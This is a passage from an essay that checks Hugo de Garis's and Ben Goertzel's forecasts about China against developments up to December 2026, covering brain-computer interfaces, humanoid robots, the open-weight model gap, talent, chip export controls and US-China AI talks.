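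One branch of brain research has started to become an industry in China. The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* (2026) describes a wave of start-ups making brain-computer interfaces with government-led support. In June 2026, two men in different cities played chess against each other from their beds, using NeuroXess chips implanted on the surface of their brains. This is a kind of state-backed brain industry, but it connects human brains to machines, whereas de Garis wanted to manufacture artificial brains.

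### Wuhan's experiment

In Wuhan, where de Garis held his first Chinese post, state institutes are trying to reach AGI through what they call embodiment, the idea that an AI should learn by acting in an environment and observing the results, not only from a fixed store of text and images. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the same development zone.

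The first began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and the zone announced a platform to supply AI to the city's industry. By September 2024, Wuhan's AI computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies. The second is a "large-scale social simulator" from an institute that Peking University set up in November 2022. It represents a society of millions of people as interacting software agents in a 3D environment, and draws on data about real individuals, groups and public services. Its developers want officials to use it to test policies, monitor crowd movements and get early warning of trouble. They also expect the AI to become more intelligent as it learns from this activity.

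It is unclear whether contact with the city will make the AI more general. Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own announcements, and Hannas and colleagues report no test in which it did. The simulator's world is also virtual, even though real data goes into it. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if the trial succeeds or seems promising.

In 2009 Goertzel thought China would need foreign research leaders to take the lead in AGI. The two scientists who head the simulator institute, Zhu Songchun and Wu Zhiqiang, both returned from professorships at American universities, so China found at least some of its leaders among its own emigrants. Their work has no connection with de Garis apart from the city.

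### Robots in the home

In late 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidance on humanoid robots that called for a "brain" based on large AI models and for volume production by 2025. The guidance is closer to de Garis's 2008 advice than anything in the national brain programme, though it came 15 years later and relies on a different kind of AI.

Humanoid robots increasingly run on large neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Wang and colleagues describe an early example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 of July 2023. Engineers train such networks on recorded examples by the standard method, not by evolving separate modules. Walking and balance are a little closer to de Garis's approach, because robots often learn them in simulation by trial and error, with a score for each attempt that works much like his fitness test.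 Chinese companies also employ people to guide robots through everyday tasks repeatedly to produce training data, a job that distantly resembles that of his "brain workers".

Volume production of humanoid robots has started on a small scale. Estimates of worldwide shipments in 2025 range from roughly 13,000 to 18,000 robots, most of them made by Chinese companies such as AgiBot and Unitree. The main buyers were laboratories, universities, firms testing robots in factories, and organisers of shows and exhibitions. Few of the robots went to private homes.

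Robot vacuum cleaners are the household robots that people do buy. Manufacturers sell about 20 million a year, and Chinese brands such as Roborock and Ecovacs lead the market. The American company iRobot, which made the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan to hand ownership to its Chinese manufacturer. De Garis was right that China could become the leading maker of home robots, at least of this kind. But these robots only have to map a floor and avoid furniture, and he had far more intelligent ones in mind.

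Cleaning floors is the only chore on his list that robots do reliably in millions of homes. In 2025, humanoids could load a dishwasher in demonstrations, often slowly or with a person controlling them remotely, but they were far from doing it every day in unfamiliar kitchens. No major manufacturer offered one to look after children unsupervised. His list also included reading stories and teaching, which language models can do on a phone, so part of the reason he gave for buying a robot no longer applies.

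The size of the market is the biggest problem for his forecast. If 20,000 humanoids sold for $20,000 each, the price of de Garis's NAO, they would bring in $400 million a year. Robot vacuum cleaners, at a few hundred dollars each, bring in perhaps $10 billion. The car industry sells around 90 million vehicles a year, worth more than $2 trillion, and it may not be the world's largest industry. Even if humanoid sales in 2026 are ten times those of 2025, they will come to about $4 billion. Humanoid sales would have to double about every five months from 2025 to match car sales by 2030.

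## Has China become the leading power in AI?

China is a close second to the United States in AI. As of December 2026, American companies have the best models, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also publishes the most AI papers and files the most AI patents.

### The best models

Most leading American companies sell access to their models but keep the parameters private, while many Chinese companies publish theirs. Comparing the best open-weight models with the best proprietary ones therefore gives a rough measure of the gap between the two countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts how many days before an open-weight model a public proprietary model first scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1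 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. Its successor, Fable 5.2, leads with 368.

The 93-day figure depends partly on the date of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counts only public models, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A Chinese company may also have a proprietary model better than Kimi, in which case the gap is shorter than 93 days.

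On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a version of the index that covers hacking and defence. That score falls between those of two models from the American company OpenAI, GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so in October GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The best American models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

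The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older Chinese models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it put them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A model half a year behind still has serious abilities. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each.

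Stanford University's annual AI Index compares American and Chinese models by their ratings on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In May 2023, the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). By March 2026, the American lead was 39 points, 1,503 to 1,464, or 2.7 per cent (The Next Web, 2026).

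That percentage means little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The chess formula is more informative because it shows how often voters prefer the stronger model. With a 300-point lead, they prefer it about 85 per cent of the time, and with a 39-point lead, about 56 per cent. Most users would hardly notice a 39-point lead. But voters can only judge answers they can check, so Arena is a poor guide to the hardest work, where the other indexes still show a gap of months.

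### American companies that use Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), companies use the models mainly because they are cheap and easy to customise, and because they work well.

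Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. These examples don't show how common such use is, but the lawmakers' committees concluded that it was already widespread and hard to track. Spending figures don't measure it either, because neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

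The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is partly fair, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. The chairmen mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but such restrictions would mainly affect future models.

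They also complain that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, eleven days after they published their findings. Raschka estimates that Ergo is 177 days behind the best proprietary models, so China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

### Papers, patents, people and money

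The Next Web, citing the AI Index, reports that China accounts for 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2 per cent of AI publications. These figures measure volume, but CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents, which suggests that they have more influence on later inventions.

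The United States also has far more private money. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. The true ratio is smaller because these totals leave out Chinese government investment through public funds.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. The existing workforce will not shrink as fast, since most people who have already moved will presumably stay for some time. If arrivals remain this low, the United States will have to train many more of its own researchers to keep its lead.

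### How China caught up

Chinese companies reached this position with gradient descent, the kind of training that de Garis chose not to use. A language model is a very large neural network. During training, it predicts the next word in a piece of text. The computer measures the error, then works backwards through the network to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers repeat this process over trillions of words.

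Evolution gets much less information from each trial than gradient descent does. A candidate network receives one score, and the computer has to discover by chance which mutations improve it. Gradient descent calculates a correction for every weight at once, so it remains practical for very large networks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That is about 56,000 times the 50 million connections that de Garis's team hoped to run at Xiamen.

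Gradient descent also removes the human bottleneck in de Garis's method. The network is trained to predict the next word in a text, and the text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to write a fitness test for each skill. The same network learns to translate, write programs and answer questions without brain architects dividing the work among modules.

DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, made China's progress famous. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 partly by letting it attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding correct answers. This is a little like de Garis's fitness test, except that the rewards determined gradient corrections instead of which networks survived.

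R1 alarmed investors, partly because DeepSeek had said that V3, the model it was built on, cost only about $6 million to train. That figure covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, cite expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars for computing. R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena in February 2025, but by Raschka's measure it was 130 days behind when it came out.

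According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek succeeded with R1 by moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies. It says Moonshot succeeded with Kimi K3 by doing the known things well on a large scale, including data, algorithms and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers did this with answers they collected from American models through fraudulent accounts. Some of the committees' evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference distillation made. If the committees are right, China's position is weaker than the test scores suggest, because distillation works best when someone else has a better model to copy.

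### The reasons given in 2008 and 2009

De Garis expected China's huge population to give it an advantage. China has about four times as many people as the United States but less AI talent. India overtook China as the most populous country in 2023 and has no model near the top of these rankings. The new method also needs fewer people than de Garis's approach with "brain workers" would have. The seven main papers that DeepSeek published up to April 2026 have 356 authors in total, many of whom worked on only some of the papers. A large population gives companies more graduates to choose from, but only if the country has good universities.

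De Garis's other main reason for expecting China to lead was its economic growth, which was about 10 per cent a year when he wrote. Growth slowed as the country became richer. In 2025 the Chinese economy grew by 5 per cent, according to official figures, and the American economy by about 2 per cent. Growth helped China to catch up by paying for universities, laboratories and a large technology industry, but Chinese companies still had less money than their American rivals.

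State direction is harder to assess. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers absorb heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China's cabinet has also ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The state trained many of the researchers too. Zegart and Johnston linked 53 of the 211 DeepSeek authors they studied to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliated institutes. But no government agency designed R1 or Kimi, whereas CABA was supposed to employ the engineers itself. Companies also dominate worldwide, producing over 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*.

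Goertzel thought that China would need foreign research leaders, and DeepSeek is good evidence against him. In a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and just four had never been at one. A quarter had been at an American institution, most for a single year.

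The catalogue probably mixes up some of these people with others of the same name. It lists DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. Such errors would mostly add foreign jobs the researchers never had, so the share with purely Chinese careers may be higher than the study found.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering all seven DeepSeek papers. It found that 145 of 271 researchers, or 53.5 per cent, had purely Chinese careers, but only ten of the 31 who worked on every paper did. Experience abroad may therefore matter more among the core staff than in the company as a whole. Most of the researchers who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, so DeepSeek got much of its foreign experience from returning Chinese researchers, whereas Goertzel had wanted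 to recruit foreigners.

### Chips

Neither de Garis's argument for China nor Goertzel's list of obstacles includes the possibility that the United States would stop China from buying the best chips. De Garis relied on Moore's law to improve hardware everywhere. By 2011 his project in Xiamen was evolving its modules on processors from Nvidia, the American company whose chips later became the main hardware for training AI.

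The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. It also restricts sales of the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) explain that these restrictions matter because SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, but its best chip for 2026 has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei will also make only about 1.5 million chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's output, so Nvidia's chips will provide roughly 25 times as much computing power in total. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

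Data centres show a similar imbalance. Since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured its cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity its computers could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, though the real number could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

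China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the US. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but China still has to make or buy enough of them.

China has a tenth of the computing power but is only a few months behind in models, partly because Chinese companies have had access to more hardware than they have at home. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the American restrictions, lists smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented in data centres just outside China, along with the outputs of American models. Publishing a model's weights also lets its developer reach more users than its own computers could serve, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out.

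In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against all three sources that Parekh lists. Models available in December are weak evidence of the effect, because developers trained them before these actions. Export controls did not stop Chinese companies from getting within months of the leaders, but they may have stopped those companies from overtaking, especially if future progress depends on much more computing power.

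### Rivalry and the balance of power

De Garis correctly predicted that the United States and China would become rivals in AI. He imagined their defence ministries competing over robot soldiers, but so far the dispute has mostly concerned chips, copied models and hacking. He also expected that neither government would dare to fall behind. American officials now treat a Chinese lead as a threat, as the chip controls and the House investigation illustrate.

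The two governments are also talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

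These commitments concern how the two countries use AI and keep control of it. Neither government has agreed to stop building more capable systems, so the talks do not yet contradict de Garis's view that rivalry would keep both sides building. But the talks suggest that rivals can discuss limits while they compete, a possibility his account of the arms race largely excludes.

His larger forecast, that China would become "the century's dominant power", has no deadline before 2100. At market exchange rates, which are better for comparing what countries can buy abroad, the Chinese economy produced about $19.5 trillion in 2025 and the American economy about $30.7 trillion. That made China's a little under two thirds as large, down from about three quarters in 2021. Adjusted for China's lower prices, which is better for comparing how much people can buy at home, its economy is already roughly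 30 per cent larger than the American one. The United States also spends about three times as much as China on its armed forces at market rates.

If 2025 growth rates continued and exchange rates and relative prices stayed the same, China's economy would catch up at market exchange rates in about 16 years, in the early 2040s. It may take longer, because China's population has been falling since 2022 and its economic growth has been slowing for more than a decade.
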